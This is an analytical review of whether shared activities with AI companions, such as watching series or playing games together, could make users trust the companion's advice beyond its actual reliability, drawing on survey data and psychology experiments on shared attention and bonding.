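# Why bonding through shared experience can separate users' trust in an AI assistant from its reliability

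## The question and the terms it needs

AI companions are programs that people use for company as well as information. Most run on large language models, as ChatGPT and Gemini do, and some can follow what a user is watching, playing or pointing a camera at. Research suggests that people who attend to something together tend to feel closer, even when neither has shown any particular competence. If people come to feel that way about an AI system, the closeness may also affect how readily they take its advice, including advice unrelated to what they did together.

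Suppose a woman spends most evenings of one month with an AI companion. They watch two television series together, and the companion comments on the plots. On other nights she plays a game while the companion follows her screen and warns her about enemies she has missed. In the fifth week she has a sore back, and she asks the companion whether she can take a supermarket painkiller with the blood thinner she is already on. The companion answers at once, in the voice she knows. She can follow the answer, check it with a pharmacist or ignore it.

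Nothing in that month tested the companion's medical knowledge. It may still know drug interactions very well, and its correct reading of a game is some evidence of general ability, which counts for something in medicine too. But this evidence is thin, and she could have had much the same month with a companion that gets drug interactions wrong. She now feels close to the companion. The question is whether that feeling changes what she does with its answer, and whether the effect is as large when the answer is wrong as when it is right.

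### What the terms mean

*Shared attention* means attending to something while aware that another person or machine is attending to it too. Two strangers in a cinema have it once they notice each other watching. *Joint attention* is the stronger form, in which each also knows that the other knows the attention is shared, as when the strangers exchange a look after a bad line of dialogue. A *co-attender* is the person or machine with whom one shares attention.

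These terms come from the study of people, and applying them to a machine takes some care. A program can receive the same video as the user and respond to it, and the user can feel that it is following along whether or not it is aware of anything. That feeling is enough for the user's half of shared attention. Joint attention requires more of the other party, and current systems probably do not provide it. Only experiments can show whether the difference affects the user.

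A *bond* is felt closeness to and liking for a partner, however competent one thinks the partner is. The woman in the example can be fond of her companion and still think it is hopeless at arithmetic. One-sided bonds are an old subject. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) traces the term "parasocial interaction" to Horton and Wohl, who used it for the one-sided emotional relationships that audiences formed with radio and television figures. Unlike a newsreader, an AI companion answers, which gives the user some experience of reciprocity. Memory may add to this. According to the literature review in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a paper on teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, users can experience their conversations as part of a shared history when the system remembers what they told it and adapts its later responses.

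Two kinds of trust matter here. *Cognitive trust* is the belief that a partner will perform a task correctly, as in "it will get the interaction right." *Affective trust* is the sense that a partner cares and is emotionally safe, as in "it would never let me come to harm." A devoted friend with no medical training deserves a lot of affective trust, but very little cognitive trust about blood thinners.

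*Reliance* is whether a person follows, checks or rejects advice. It is behaviour, so it can differ from trust. Someone may tell an interviewer that she distrusts chatbots and then take the tablet one suggests because the pharmacy has closed. *Reliability* is how often the assistant's answers are correct in the domain at issue. The domain matters because a companion can be very reliable about a game and unreliable about medicines, and an average over the two would not help the woman with the sore back.

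*Calibrated trust* rises and falls with reliability, so that a person follows right advice more often than wrong advice. *Overreliance* is following wrong advice. One source of calibration is *outcome feedback*, which is information received after a decision about whether the advice was correct. In a game, this feedback often arrives within seconds, as when a player is told that an enemy is behind a door and opens it. With medicines, it may never arrive. Someone who takes two drugs together and feels fine has learned little about whether the combination is safe, because a risky combination can cause no noticeable harm most of the time.

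### The argument

With these terms the worry takes the form of an argument with four premises.

1. Attending to something together creates a bond, and this bond does not depend on how things turn out.
2. The same happens when the co-attender is an AI system.
3. The bond raises the user's reliance on the system's advice.
4. Ordinary use does not correct the error.

If all four hold, reliance tracks reliability less well than it would have done without the shared hours.

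Each premise can fail separately. People might feel closer to a co-attender after a win and less close after a defeat, so the bond would carry at least some information about who gives good advice in the game. They might enjoy an AI companion's remarks but still regard it as software reacting to a video feed, and never bond with it. A bond might form without affecting whether users follow the assistant's advice, just as many people love a friend but would not ask that friend about drug interactions. Even a misplaced readiness to follow advice could be short-lived if users discover wrong answers often enough to learn where the system is weak.

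The third premise also needs careful reading, because more reliance is not in itself a mistake. If the companion answers 98 of every 100 drug questions correctly and the user used to disregard half of its answers, a bond that made her follow more of them would help her overall. But she might have followed a companion that answered only 70 correctly just as readily. The conclusion follows only if the bond raises reliance whether or not the advice is right. If it mainly raised reliance on correct answers, trust would become better calibrated.

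Closeness could even improve the advice. A user who feels at ease may mention the other tablets she takes, or the drinking she would hide from a doctor, and a system with the full facts is more likely to give a correct answer. Disclosure can't make up for relevant knowledge the system lacks, but reliability may still change as the relationship develops, so a fair test of the argument has to measure it rather than assume it is constant.

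No published experiment appears to have covered every step from sharing attention with a language model to acting on its wrong advice. The premises therefore rest on separate bodies of evidence, including some studies that did not involve AI.

### Who the users are

The most useful recent figures come from a May 2026 YouGov survey of internet-using adults in the United States, conducted for Elon University. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) classes 27% of respondents as "AI companion users". The Center's summary page (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026) describes them as people who have "social interactions" with language models and have built bonds of connection, confidence and trust with them.

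The definition behind the figure is much looser than that description. A companion user is anyone who uses a language model at least occasionally and has, in the past six months, used one for at least one of seven purposes, including simple entertainment. The full tables, which Rainie and Husser (2026) published under the same title, cover 1,000 companion users out of 4,031 people in the screening sample, with a margin of error of plus or minus 3.68 points. Entertainment was the most common social purpose at 66%, followed by advice on personal matters at 38%, discussing feelings at 32%, sharing thoughts and experiences at 29%, company when lonely at 20%, role-play at 17% and romantic chat at 9%. Since 38% had asked for personal advice, at most 62% can have qualified through entertainment alone, but that group could still be large.

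How many of these people have a bond with an AI system depends heavily on how the question is worded. When Rainie and Husser offered three descriptions of the relationship, 45% chose "just a tool" and only 17% chose the one that described AI as somewhat like a friend or confidante. But 31% of the same respondents said they considered AI a friend, and 42% agreed that their interactions with it were a kind of friendship. By the strictest of these wordings, a little under 5% of American adults online have something like a bond with AI, which is still a great many people but far fewer than the headline figure.

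The survey also covers both kinds of trust. Some 46% put complete trust or a lot of trust in the information and advice they get from AI, while 36% agreed that AI cares about their well-being. Closeness and trust are both more common among people who use AI more often. Among daily users, 66% trust the advice completely or quite a lot, and 50% feel emotionally connected to at least one AI tool. Among those who use AI only a few times a year, the shares are 11% and 14%, although that group has only about 80 people. These figures don't support the argument, since people may have become daily users because they found the advice good, and nobody checked whether the advice was correct.

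Companion users commonly turn to AI for medical questions as well as entertainment. 67% had at some point used AI to explore health or lifestyle matters and 66% had used it for entertainment, so at least a third must have done both. When asked about conversations on their health problems, 61% called them very or moderately helpful, 6% called them not helpful, and 15% said they did not discuss the subject. These are users' own ratings, and users can rate a wrong answer as helpful because it reassured them.

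Most of these people do not use a specialised companion app. In the previous six months, 83% had used ChatGPT and 64% Gemini, but only 8% had used Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. The program people use for company is therefore often the same one they ask about medicines, so they have no change of product to remind them that the task has changed.

Rainie and Husser did not ask about watching or playing something together with AI. The closest item was about using AI to pass the time, either when bored or while doing something else such as driving or cooking, and 39% had done so. Two-thirds of companion users communicate with AI mostly by text. So evenings like those in the opening example are probably still unusual, and the 27% figure doesn't measure how common they are.

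### Products that offer shared activities

Several products offer shared experiences with an AI. Replika, a companion app from 2017, advertises calls in which users show it what they are seeing and "talk it through in the moment", and invites them to explore the internet with it. Its help page also lists games and role-play. According to Vodafone, Replika users can pay for video calls in which the companion comments on their facial expressions, their clothing or objects in the room. A smaller app, *her/him*, runs on Google's Gemini, offers screen sharing and promises a companion that "sees what you see".

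Friend, a $129 pendant, was also advertised as something to watch television with. One of its slogans in the New York subway read "I'll binge the entire series with you." Roytburg (2025), in *People destroyed the ‘friend.com’ AI necklace ads with graffiti*, describes the pendant as a microphone and a Bluetooth chip, with an always-listening mode that sends what it picks up to Gemini. The pendant would presumably pick up only the sound of a series, so its owner could easily overestimate how much of the experience it had shared. The company had sold about 3,000 pendants by October 2025.

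In games, an AI companion can take part as well as watch. *F.A.C.U.L* (2025) presents a teammate for the commercial shooter *Arena Breakout: Infinite* that follows open-ended commands in ordinary language. *I Built an AI Companion That Actually Plays With You* (Kalogiros, 2026) describes a dog, built by one developer for the role-playing game Skyrim, that fights and fetches alongside the player. The stated aim is for the dog to remember shared experiences and change over time. It is less clear how many players want such companions. In May 2026, Microsoft announced that it was cancelling its Copilot assistant for Xbox consoles. Asha Sharma, who made the decision, explained that console players "aren't excited about that experience" (Parreno, 2026, *It Was An Xbox Decision*).

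Some users experience such systems as company in their activities. Participants in *If I Can See You* (2026), a study of AI companions with virtual bodies that appear in the user's surroundings, felt that the companion was nearby, could see what they were doing and could sometimes join in. They also found it intrusive when it competed for their attention.

The quality of a game companion's advice, even about the game, is a separate matter. In *CoPlay*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a test from 818 first-person recordings of nine games. In one part, a model receives a player's question and 16 still frames from the preceding minute, without sound, and has to reply as a cheerful gaming buddy. A reply passes only if the advice is sound and the encouragement fits the situation, so correct advice with clumsy encouragement fails. The best of eight leading models passed on 14.5% of the advice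 questions, and a model the researchers trained for the purpose passed on 34.3%. The eight could probably do better, because they ran with hidden reasoning switched off where their providers allowed it. No player interacted with the models during the test, so the scores don't measure how anyone would have felt about the companion. They do show that models can supply a cheerful manner much more easily than correct advice that fits the moment.

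## How attending together intensifies an experience

The argument begins with the claim that attending to something together creates a bond. Psychologists have also studied how shared attention affects people's experience of the thing they attend to. In an effect they call *amplification*, a shared experience feels more intense than the same experience unshared, whether it is pleasant or unpleasant. A funny scene would be funnier in company, and a sad one sadder. This differs from a bond, since someone can enjoy a film more in company without caring about the person in the next seat. But if amplification is real, hours spent with a co-attender are more vivid than hours spent alone, which would make it easier for a bond to form.

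### The chocolate experiments

The best-known evidence comes from Boothby, Clark and Bargh (2014). *Shared Experiences Are Amplified* sought to separate the effect of having the same experience as someone else from the effects of conversation and of company alone. In the first study, 23 female Yale undergraduates each met a research assistant posing as a second participant. The two chatted for a few minutes, then sat side by side at a table without speaking. The researchers had told the assistant to act "stoic", according to The New Republic's *Share Your Chocolate. It’ll Make It Taste Better*, so her face should have revealed little.

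Each student expected to do several activities in random order, including tasting chocolate and looking at a booklet of paintings, but she only tasted chocolate. She ate one piece while the assistant also ate one, and another while the assistant looked through the booklet. The Association for Psychological Science's *Sharing Makes Both Good and Bad Experiences More Intense* explains that both pieces came from the same bar of 70% dark chocolate, though she believed they were different chocolates. She spent about a minute on each piece and then rated it on scales from 0 to 10.

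The students liked the chocolate more, and found it more flavourful, when the assistant was eating it too. When asked how much the assistant had influenced their ratings, on a scale from 0 to 6, nearly three-quarters answered 0.

To test whether sharing simply makes everything a little nicer, Boothby, Clark and Bargh ran a second study with a bitter 90% dark chocolate that people in a pre-test had found unpleasant. The 22 women in this study liked the chocolate less when the assistant ate it with them. Sharing therefore strengthened people's reactions, whether pleasant or unpleasant.

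Because the assistant sat at the table during both tastings, her mere presence can't explain the difference. But nobody in either study tasted the chocolate alone, so it is unclear which condition changed the taste. A participant sitting next to someone with a booklet may wonder what is in it and pay less attention to the chocolate. Part of the difference could then come from distraction in the unshared tasting rather than intensification in the shared one.

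The samples were also very small. Pacific Standard's *To Intensify an Experience, Bring a Friend* reports 23 and 22 participants, so the two studies tested 45 young women at one university. Researchers often measure an effect by *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By a common convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. A study that compares two tastings by 23 people has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if *d* is about 0.6 or more. Studies this small also tend to overestimate the effects they do find.

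### Emotions and moods in groups

*Feeling More Together* (Shteynberg, Hirsh and colleagues, 2014) tested the same idea with emotions. Participants believed that members of their own group were attending to the same thing at the same moment. The researchers compared this with attending alone, with strangers, and at a different time from the group.

In the first of five experiments, frightening advertisements felt scarier when participants thought their group was watching too. In the second, group attention made people sadder when they saw unpleasant images and happier when they saw pleasant ones, but neutral images had no such effect. In the third, group attention made viewers of a video about homelessness sadder, and the sadder viewers gave more to charities for homeless people. The last two used a sad video and an amusing one, and group attention again strengthened the matching emotion.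 The donations are the most relevant result here because shared attention affected what people did as well as how they felt.

In the same year, Shteynberg, Hirsh, Galinsky and Knight published *Shared Attention Increases Mood Infusion*, four experiments on how viewers' own moods affect their judgement of an object. People in a good mood rated an object more favourably when they believed that others like them were looking at it too, and people in a bad mood rated it less favourably. The effect was weaker when the others were unlike them or looking at something else, and when there were no others. A co-attender can therefore intensify a reaction that it did nothing to cause. For example, someone in a good mood may think better of a mediocre series because she watched it with company.

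### Why sharing might intensify a reaction

Shteynberg drew these findings together in a theory of shared attention in 2015. He proposed that people devote more mental resources to something when they feel that "we" are attending to it than when they attend alone. In his account, they process it more deeply, so its pleasant or unpleasant features and their existing mood both affect them more. A neutral image has few such features to process, which fits the second emotion experiment. The theory also predicts better memory. In an earlier study by Shteynberg, people remembered words better when they believed that members of their own group were studying the same words, even though the groups were based on something as minor as avatar colour.

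To test the theory, Shteynberg, Hirsh and colleagues asked participants in the last two emotion experiments to list the thoughts they had during the video, then calculated what percentage were about its content. The percentage was higher under group attention, and statistically it accounted for at least part of the stronger emotion. This supports the theory, but not decisively, because the researchers measured the thoughts without controlling them, and a person who is already sadder about a video will probably think about it more.

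Boothby, Clark and Bargh favour a slightly different explanation. They suggest that people wonder what their partner is thinking, which leads them back to whatever the partner is attending to. In their example, two friends are listening to Stravinsky's *Rite of Spring*, and thinking about the friend means thinking about the music, because the music is on the friend's mind. Either explanation could account for why the students in the bitter chocolate study reported feeling more absorbed in the tasting, and more in tune with the assistant, when both were eating.

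*Behavioral and EEG Measures Show no Amplifying Effects of Shared Attention* (Mairon, Nahum and colleagues, 2020) tested for the extra attention more directly. Participants counted pictures of flowers that appeared among pleasant, unpleasant and neutral photographs. Each person did this once alone and once at the same time as another person in the room, while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity (EEG). They then took a memory test on the photographs.

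People counted less accurately together than alone, averaging 86% against 94%, though they should have counted better together if shared attention brings more mental resources to a task. Two brain responses, one that marks attention to a target and one that is usually larger for emotional pictures, did not differ reliably between the conditions. Memory did not differ either, and the memory data favoured no difference over some difference by a factor of nearly eight.

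These results are evidence against a general boost to attention, but they don't show whether attending together amplifies feelings, because Mairon and colleagues did not ask participants how the photographs made them feel. Unlike in the chocolate studies, participants who worked alone had nobody else in the room, so those who worked together may have counted worse because company distracted them. The task was also to count flowers, which meant participants had to ignore the emotional photographs.

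### Whether the effect depends on closeness

The assistant in the chocolate studies was a near stranger to the participant, but the two women had talked first. *Psychological Distance Moderates the Amplification of Shared Experience* (Boothby, Smith and colleagues, 2016) varied social closeness in one study and physical closeness in the other, and found that both affect how much sharing amplifies an experience. Participants found chocolate more flavourful and more likeable when they ate it with someone they had spent ten minutes getting to know than when they ate it with a stranger.

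A year later, in *The world looks better together*, Boothby, Smith and colleagues (2017) studied real relationships and added the missing comparison with being alone. In their first study, 70 people rated photographs of scenes such as landscapes and sculptures, 34 of them alone and 36 in silent pairs. Sharing made no overall difference, with average liking at 5.81 out of 10 in pairs and 5.65 alone (*d* = 0.13). The ratings did differ between the groups when the researchers separated pairs who already knew each other from pairs who did not.

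The researchers made that division after a null result, and it left only eight pairs (16 participants) who knew each other. The analysis also treated the two members of a pair as independent, although they had sat through the same session. The second study is more informative because the researchers randomly assigned people to view the pictures with someone close to them, with a stranger or alone. People liked the pictures more with a close partner than alone, and less with a stranger than alone, so strangers may dampen a pleasant experience.

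Boothby and colleagues add that in every earlier study to find such an enhancement, the experimenters had first tried to make participants feel connected to their partner. If people need to feel some closeness before sharing intensifies an experience, amplification can strengthen a bond but can't explain how one begins. The closeness required may be slight, though. In the laboratory, a few minutes of small talk seems to have been enough, and so was belonging to the same invented group.

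### Intensified or just more pleasant

Some studies find that sharing affects feelings without always amplifying them. In a conference poster, *Shared Experiences Make Us Feel Better, Not Worse*, Ogawa, Pinellii and Higgins (2021) reported that sharing strengthened positive feelings about something pleasant but did not strengthen negative feelings about something unpleasant. In an earlier brain-imaging study by Wagner and colleagues, participants felt better when they believed a friend was viewing the same picture, even if the picture was unpleasant.

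*The Influence of Shared Attention and Friendship on Emotional Processing* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest experiment of this kind, with 22 pairs of friends and 17 pairs of strangers. The partners sat facing each other but with a screen between them, and each looked at 360 images. Before every image, a message told them whether their partner would see the same image or a different one. After each image, they rated how pleasant they felt on a nine-point scale. Chen and colleagues conclude that shared attention makes people feel more positive about both pleasant and unpleasant images.

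The data provide very little support for that conclusion. With neutral images, people felt 0.10 points worse on a scale from 1 to 9 when they believed they were sharing the experience. The reported benefits of 0.15 points for pleasant images and 0.12 for unpleasant ones appear to be measured from that lower starting point, because the statistical model uses neutral images as its baseline. The net gain would then be about 0.05 points for pleasant images and 0.02 for unpleasant ones. Averaged over all the images, sharing had no detectable effect on pleasure. The abstract describes the shift as stronger among friends, but the final model of pleasure has no term that would show this.

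The EEG did show an effect of friendship. When friends, but not strangers, believed they were seeing the same image, one kind of rhythmic activity at the front of their brains became slightly more synchronised. It is hard to say what such a small difference means for what either person felt.

Chen and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the conflicting studies. People may judge an unpleasant thing more harshly when they share it, yet feel better themselves because they have company. The chocolate studies asked mainly about the chocolate, while Wagner and colleagues asked about participants' own feelings. A user could well enjoy an evening more because of the company while thinking less of the film. This distinction is useful, but it does not explain the result in *Feeling More Together*, where participants reported their own sadness and sharing increased it.

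### What happens when the experience repeats

Most of these experiments measure reactions to single pieces of chocolate, short videos or brief images. Sharing may have a different effect during longer experiences. In *Collective Satiation*, Bhargave, Montgomery and Redden asked 197 students to eat 16 Skittles of one flavour, two at a time, and to rate the experience after each pair. Some ate behind partitions, while others sat together at a table, in silence or chatting.

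The first ratings were similar in all three groups, between 77 and 80 out of 100. By the last pair of sweets, the average had fallen to 49 among the students who ate alone, 36 among those who ate together in silence and 35 among those who chatted. Bhargave and colleagues argue that people who eat together add the others' repetition to their own, because they are aware of everyone else eating yet another orange sweet too. Students in the two shared groups reported thinking about the others' eating more often, and these thoughts statistically accounted for the faster decline in their ratings.

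In a second study, 202 people viewed an online slideshow. When all 33 pictures showed Mount Fuji, people who felt more strongly that others were sharing the experience tired of it faster. When the slideshow included other Japanese scenes, the feeling of sharing did not reliably predict boredom. The researchers measured this feeling rather than creating it, so people who felt it may also have differed in other ways. Still, the two studies together suggest that the effect of sharing an experience depends on how varied it is. A game that repeats the same task might become boring sooner in company than alone, while a new episode every evening might keep its appeal in company.

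The Skittles study is also weak evidence against amplification itself, because people enjoyed the first sweets no more in company than alone. Bhargave and colleagues suggest that people who know they have 14 more to eat may judge the first two differently. That is possible, but it would mean amplification applies mainly to experiences that people expect to be brief.

### Attempts to reproduce the effect

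There appears to be no published direct replication of the chocolate studies and no meta-analysis of amplification as a whole. The closest thing to a systematic test is *Wanting without enjoying* (Jolly, Tamir and colleagues, 2019), which used new materials and several designs and found no amplification.

In one experiment, 41 people watched short funny clips and believed that a friend in another room was watching either the same clip or a different one. Average enjoyment was 2.95 out of 5 for shared clips and 2.91 for the others. In another, pairs of strangers talked for ten minutes, then watched two longer videos side by side with a divider between them. A third experiment used a happy video, a bittersweet one and a sad one, and sharing did not change reactions to any of them. In the fourth, which took place online, participants exchanged introductions with a supposed partner whose replies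 were scripted. This experiment had more than a 90% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the first experiment of *Feeling More Together*, but it also found no difference. Two further experiments, one with friends and one with frightening clips, gave the same result.

These results are compatible with a small effect but much harder to reconcile with a large one, at least for videos. In the experiment with friends, the plausible values of *d* ran from -0.20 to 0.45. Jolly and colleagues suggest that their set-ups may have been too bare, with too little contact between partners. That explanation fits the separate rooms and the online study better than it fits the pairs who had just spent ten minutes getting acquainted. The divider may matter more, because the women in the chocolate studies could see the assistant eating, whereas most of Jolly's participants had only been told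 that someone was watching the same thing.

In their other three experiments, participants chose, clip by clip, whether to watch at the same time as their study partner or separately, and each option paid between one and three cents. They consistently preferred to share, choosing it about 70% of the time, even though they rated the shared clips as no more enjoyable than the others. By sharing, they gave up 36% of what they could have earned in the first of these experiments, 26% in the second and 19% in the third. In a separate survey, respondents said they share experiences to form a social connection.

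## Whether attending together creates liking, and whether the outcome matters

Jolly's participants gave up money to watch a clip with someone else, so they presumably expected to feel closer to someone afterwards. The argument's first premise is that shared experience does bring people closer, whatever the outcome. "Whatever the outcome" can mean several things. Two people may never learn the outcome, as when they look at the same pictures and go home. The outcome may be bad through no fault of either, as when rain ruins a picnic. Or it may be bad because one of them failed, as when a friend insists on a shortcut and gets them both lost.

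An assistant that gives wrong advice is like a friend who suggests a bad shortcut, because each is to blame for the result. A bond that survives a picnic ruined through nobody's fault might not survive bad advice. If so, the bond would be some evidence of the assistant's reliability. But in most experiments on shared attention, either nobody learns the outcome or nobody present is to blame for it.

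### When nobody learns the outcome

The cleanest test comes from Wolf, Launay and Dunbar, in *Joint attention, shared goals and social bonding* (2016). They recruited 64 people in same-sex groups of four and excluded one from the analysis for not following the instructions. Two members of a group sat side by side at a computer with a divided screen. Letters flashed up on both halves, and each person watched the half marked with their initials, pressing one button for a vowel and another for a consonant. Each person did one session in which both partners watched the same half and another, with a different partner, in which the two watched opposite halves. The experimenters stayed in the room to make sure nobody talked.

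This is a strict comparison, because the partners were equally near, silent and busy in both sessions. Wolf and colleagues also withheld all scores until the end, so that success or failure could not affect how the partners felt about each other.

After each session, participants answered eight questions about their partner on scales from 0 to 100. The average was 49.5 for a partner who had watched the same half of the screen and 46.2 for one who had watched the other half. The difference of 3.3 points, with a plausible range of 0.6 to 6, is a little under 0.3 of a standard deviation. The effect is small, but it came from only about ten minutes of sorting letters in silence.

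It is less certain why partners who watched the same half felt closer. They saw the same letters, so they should have pressed the same button on nearly every trial, compared with only about half of the trials for partners who watched opposite halves. Participants may have noticed how often they matched, and moving in step with someone can itself create closeness. There was also no neutral baseline, so watching opposite halves may have pushed people apart as much as watching the same half brought them together.

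The experiment also tested shared goals. Some groups had individual targets for speed and accuracy, while others had a target for the average of the two partners' scores. This made no difference to the ratings, which averaged 48.0 with a shared target and 47.8 without one. People with a shared target responded about 11 milliseconds more slowly, so they had evidently taken in the instruction. One explanation Wolf and colleagues offer is that people bond over shared success rather than shared aims, and no participant knew whether they had succeeded. If so, the experiment measured the small effect of attending together without a known outcome, and a real success or failure could easily outweigh it.

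One of the eight questions was "How much do you trust the other participant?", so a higher total could come partly from trust, which the argument has to keep separate from a bond. The question also doesn't specify what the partner is trusted to do. People had no scores to go on, so they were probably reporting a general good impression. But the result can't show that a bond forms while trust stays the same.

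Studies of children and apes avoid this problem because the researchers measured behavior. Wolf and Tomasello (2023) describe several in *A Shared Intentionality Account of Uniquely Human Social Bonding*. Children as young as two and a half approached an adult faster after the two had watched a video together than after the child had watched it while the adult sat beside them reading a book. Chimpanzees and bonobos also approached an unfamiliar human faster when that person had watched a video with them instead of looking at a clipboard. Pairs of chimpanzees that had watched one screen together later spent more time in the same part of their enclosure than pairs that had watched separate screens.

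A further experiment compared shared and joint attention. The experimenter either exchanged a look with the child or ape in response to the start of the video, or made eye contact only later. The early look, which made the attention joint, left children more willing to approach the experimenter but had no such effect on apes. Shared attention therefore seems to create some closeness on its own, and joint attention seems to create more in humans. None of the videos had an outcome that reflected on the experimenter, and a chimpanzee learns very little about a stranger's competence from watching a video together.

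### When something bad happens and the partner is not to blame

Researchers have often used distressing films to study shared misfortune. In *Facing Sorrow as a Group Unites. Facing Sorrow in a Group Divides*, Rennung and Göritz (2015) showed clips of about four minutes to students in groups of three or four strangers. Some groups watched on one large screen. In other groups, each student watched on a laptop with earphones, and the researchers told them that their neighbours might be watching something else. The distressing clip combined a scene of dead bodies in a concentration camp, from *Schindler's List*, with a scene about the sexual abuse of children. Three other clips left people in much the same fairly cheerful mood, so the researchers combined the viewers of those clips into one comparison group.

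After the distressing clip, students who had watched on the common screen felt closer to their group than students with laptops did. They also offered more money for a cup with the group's logo on it. After the other clips, the common screen made no detectable difference. Rennung and Göritz interpret this to mean that a bad mood normally makes people cooler towards those around them, and that sharing the experience that caused the mood prevents that.

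The evidence for this is thin. Only 46 of the 198 students analysed saw the distressing clip, in perhaps a dozen groups, and the analysis treated members of the same group as independent. On each of the four measures, the type of screen explained only about 2% of the variation. The p-values ran from 0.04 to 0.056, very close to the usual cut-off of 0.05. The closeness scale also included an item on trust, so it has the same problem as the scale in the letter experiment.

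The laptop viewers in that study did not share a screen and could not know that their neighbours were seeing the same film. Chung, Mennella and colleagues (2024), in *Social bonding through shared experiences*, made a narrower change by placing an opaque curtain between the seats of half of their 56 pairs of strangers. All the pairs watched one screen together and knew it. They saw a French comedy, a documentary about suffering animals and footage of a university library, for five minutes each. Sensors recorded heart rate, breathing and skin conductance, which rises when arousal makes a person sweat slightly.

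Pairs felt about equally connected after the comedy and the documentary, and more connected after either one than after the library. But in an earlier study by Dziura and colleagues, cited by Chung and colleagues, people felt more connected after a positive video than after a negative or neutral one.

The curtain made no overall difference to how connected people felt. Among pairs who could see each other, those with higher arousal, measured by skin conductance, reported more connection, but pairs separated by a curtain showed no such pattern. Pairs without a curtain also reported more pleasant feelings during the comedy and more unpleasant ones during the documentary, which fits amplification.

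Partners did not need to have similar emotions to feel connected. Their bodily responses were no more synchronised than those of people the researchers paired from different sessions, and synchrony did not help to predict connection. This may be because participants wore face masks because of the Covid-19 pandemic. In an earlier study by Cheong and colleagues, strangers who watched a television show together felt more connected when their smiles and skin responses were more closely synchronised.

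The finding about arousal is tentative. Unusable sensor recordings reduced the main analysis to 39 pairs, and an automatic procedure chose which measures to keep. The signals also conflicted, since the more connected pairs had higher skin conductance but slower heart rates and breathing. Chung and colleagues controlled what people watched but not how aroused each pair became, so the most responsive pairs may have differed from the others in other ways. Their measure of connection also doesn't quite measure a bond, because one item asks whether nearly everyone there seemed to feel the same emotions, and a person could say yes without liking anyone.

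In these studies, the bad things happened to people on the screen, whereas *Close-knit ties through thick and thin* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gave participants bad news about themselves. In the basic version, six strangers split into two groups of three. After 12 minutes of ice-breaking questions, each person wrote down which member of their trio they would rather not work with. The experimenter then put each person in a cubicle with someone from the other trio and announced whether their own trio had accepted or rejected them. The results were fake, and the cubicle partner had no part in the supposed decision.

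Participants then rated their partner on closeness, liking, trust and the likelihood of becoming friends. In each of three experiments, partners who were both told they had been accepted felt 1.4 to 1.6 points closer, on a scale from 0 to 10, than partners with opposite results. The difference was smaller for partners who were both told they had been rejected. It was 0.3 points in the first experiment, too small to distinguish from chance with 120 people, and 0.65 points in the third, which had 300.

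Sharing a result seems to have strengthened the bond about equally whether the news was good or bad. In the second experiment, with 212 people, sharing a result added 0.99 points after acceptance and 0.92 points after rejection, compared with pairs in which only one partner received a result. Good news appears to create a stronger bond overall, possibly because accepted people felt warmer towards whoever was in the room, as a good mood tends to make people judge others more kindly. Gao and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

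On these figures, the total closeness people felt did depend on the outcome, by about one point in ten, so the first premise is false if it means that outcomes make no difference. But this does little to keep trust calibrated, because a bond helps with that only if it responds to outcomes that the partner affected. A participant who liked her partner more because a different group had accepted her had learned nothing about the partner. Similarly, users could grow fonder of an AI companion because of a victory it did nothing to bring about.

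Pain is a more extreme kind of shared misfortune. *The affiliative power of others' pain online* (Mitchell, Occhipinti and Oaten, 2022) summarises experiments in which strangers who shared a painful experience bonded and cooperated more than those who shared a painless one. In field studies of painful rituals, both performers and spectators gave more to collective causes than performers of milder rituals did.

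Mitchell and colleagues then tested whether watching other people's pain has a similar effect online. Students in different places watched real videos showing physical pain, social pain or no pain. The painful videos strengthened the impression that other viewers felt the same emotions, and this impression was linked to greater closeness and a stronger wish to spend time together. The researchers found the same pattern one week later. Such follow-ups are rare in this field, but only 91 of the 185 participants took part in this one. The researchers also measured the impression of shared emotion rather than controlling it.

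Defeats in team sports are closer to a failure by one's companions, since team-mates may well have caused some of them. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which such defeats led to identity fusion, a feeling of oneness with a group, in people who had reflected on them at length. But those people already had an allegiance to their team, so the finding is a poor guide to how someone will treat a new partner who blunders.

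### What else the bond may depend on

These experiments support a weaker conclusion than the most recent overview draws. *The Facilitating Effect and Mechanisms of Shared Attention on Interpersonal Relationships* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that shared attention consistently brings people closer, whether the thing they attend to is pleasant, unpleasant or neutral. But the common screen in Rennung and Göritz's study made no detectable difference with the more cheerful clips, and the curtain in Chung's study made no overall difference. At least one test over video calls, covered in the next section, also found no effect.

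Yuan and colleagues do set some conditions. They argue that, as with amplification, the viewer needs to feel at least slightly close to the other person beforehand, and that they must share something they can understand and endure together. They also expect closeness to strengthen shared attention, which then increases closeness. A month of evenings could therefore have a much stronger effect than a ten-minute experiment. But researchers have mostly studied single, short sessions, so there is little evidence on whether the effect accumulates or fades as the novelty wears off.

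In the largest experiment in the review, Haj-Mohamadi, Fles and Shteynberg (2018) assigned 447 students to attend to material about evolution or creationism, either at the same time as a partner or at a different time. The partner was a member of the research team, and a creativity task beforehand made the student feel slightly close to them. Yuan and colleagues report that attending at the same time increased closeness only when the material affirmed what the student already believed, not when it contradicted those beliefs or was mixed.

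An attack on one's beliefs may therefore be harder to share than sorrow. People watching a harrowing film can assume that everyone else is upset too, but a student whose beliefs are attacked can't be sure whether their partner agrees with the attack. The experiment had no neutral material, so it does not show that people need affirmation to bond. The letters in Wolf, Launay and Dunbar's experiment did not affirm anyone's beliefs, and closeness still rose slightly. In any case, people who choose their own entertainment will usually avoid things that attack their convictions.

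Perceived similarity is the explanation with the most direct support. After the distressing film, students who had watched together saw themselves as more similar to their group, and this statistically accounted for their greater closeness. Gao and colleagues found the same kind of link in all three experiments, though in the first it held only for shared acceptance. But participants rated similarity and closeness in the same questionnaire, so the statistics can't show which came first. Someone who has warmed to a stranger may well notice more in common with them.

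Another possibility is that people merely sort others into "us" and "them". Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people favour members of their own group even when the grouping is trivial. In the letter experiment, two partners' initials appeared on the same side of a black bar or on opposite sides, which may have been enough to make them feel like one team or two. Wolf and colleagues raise this explanation and also suggest that sharing attention leads people to think about what is in the other person's mind, which makes a stranger seem more familiar.

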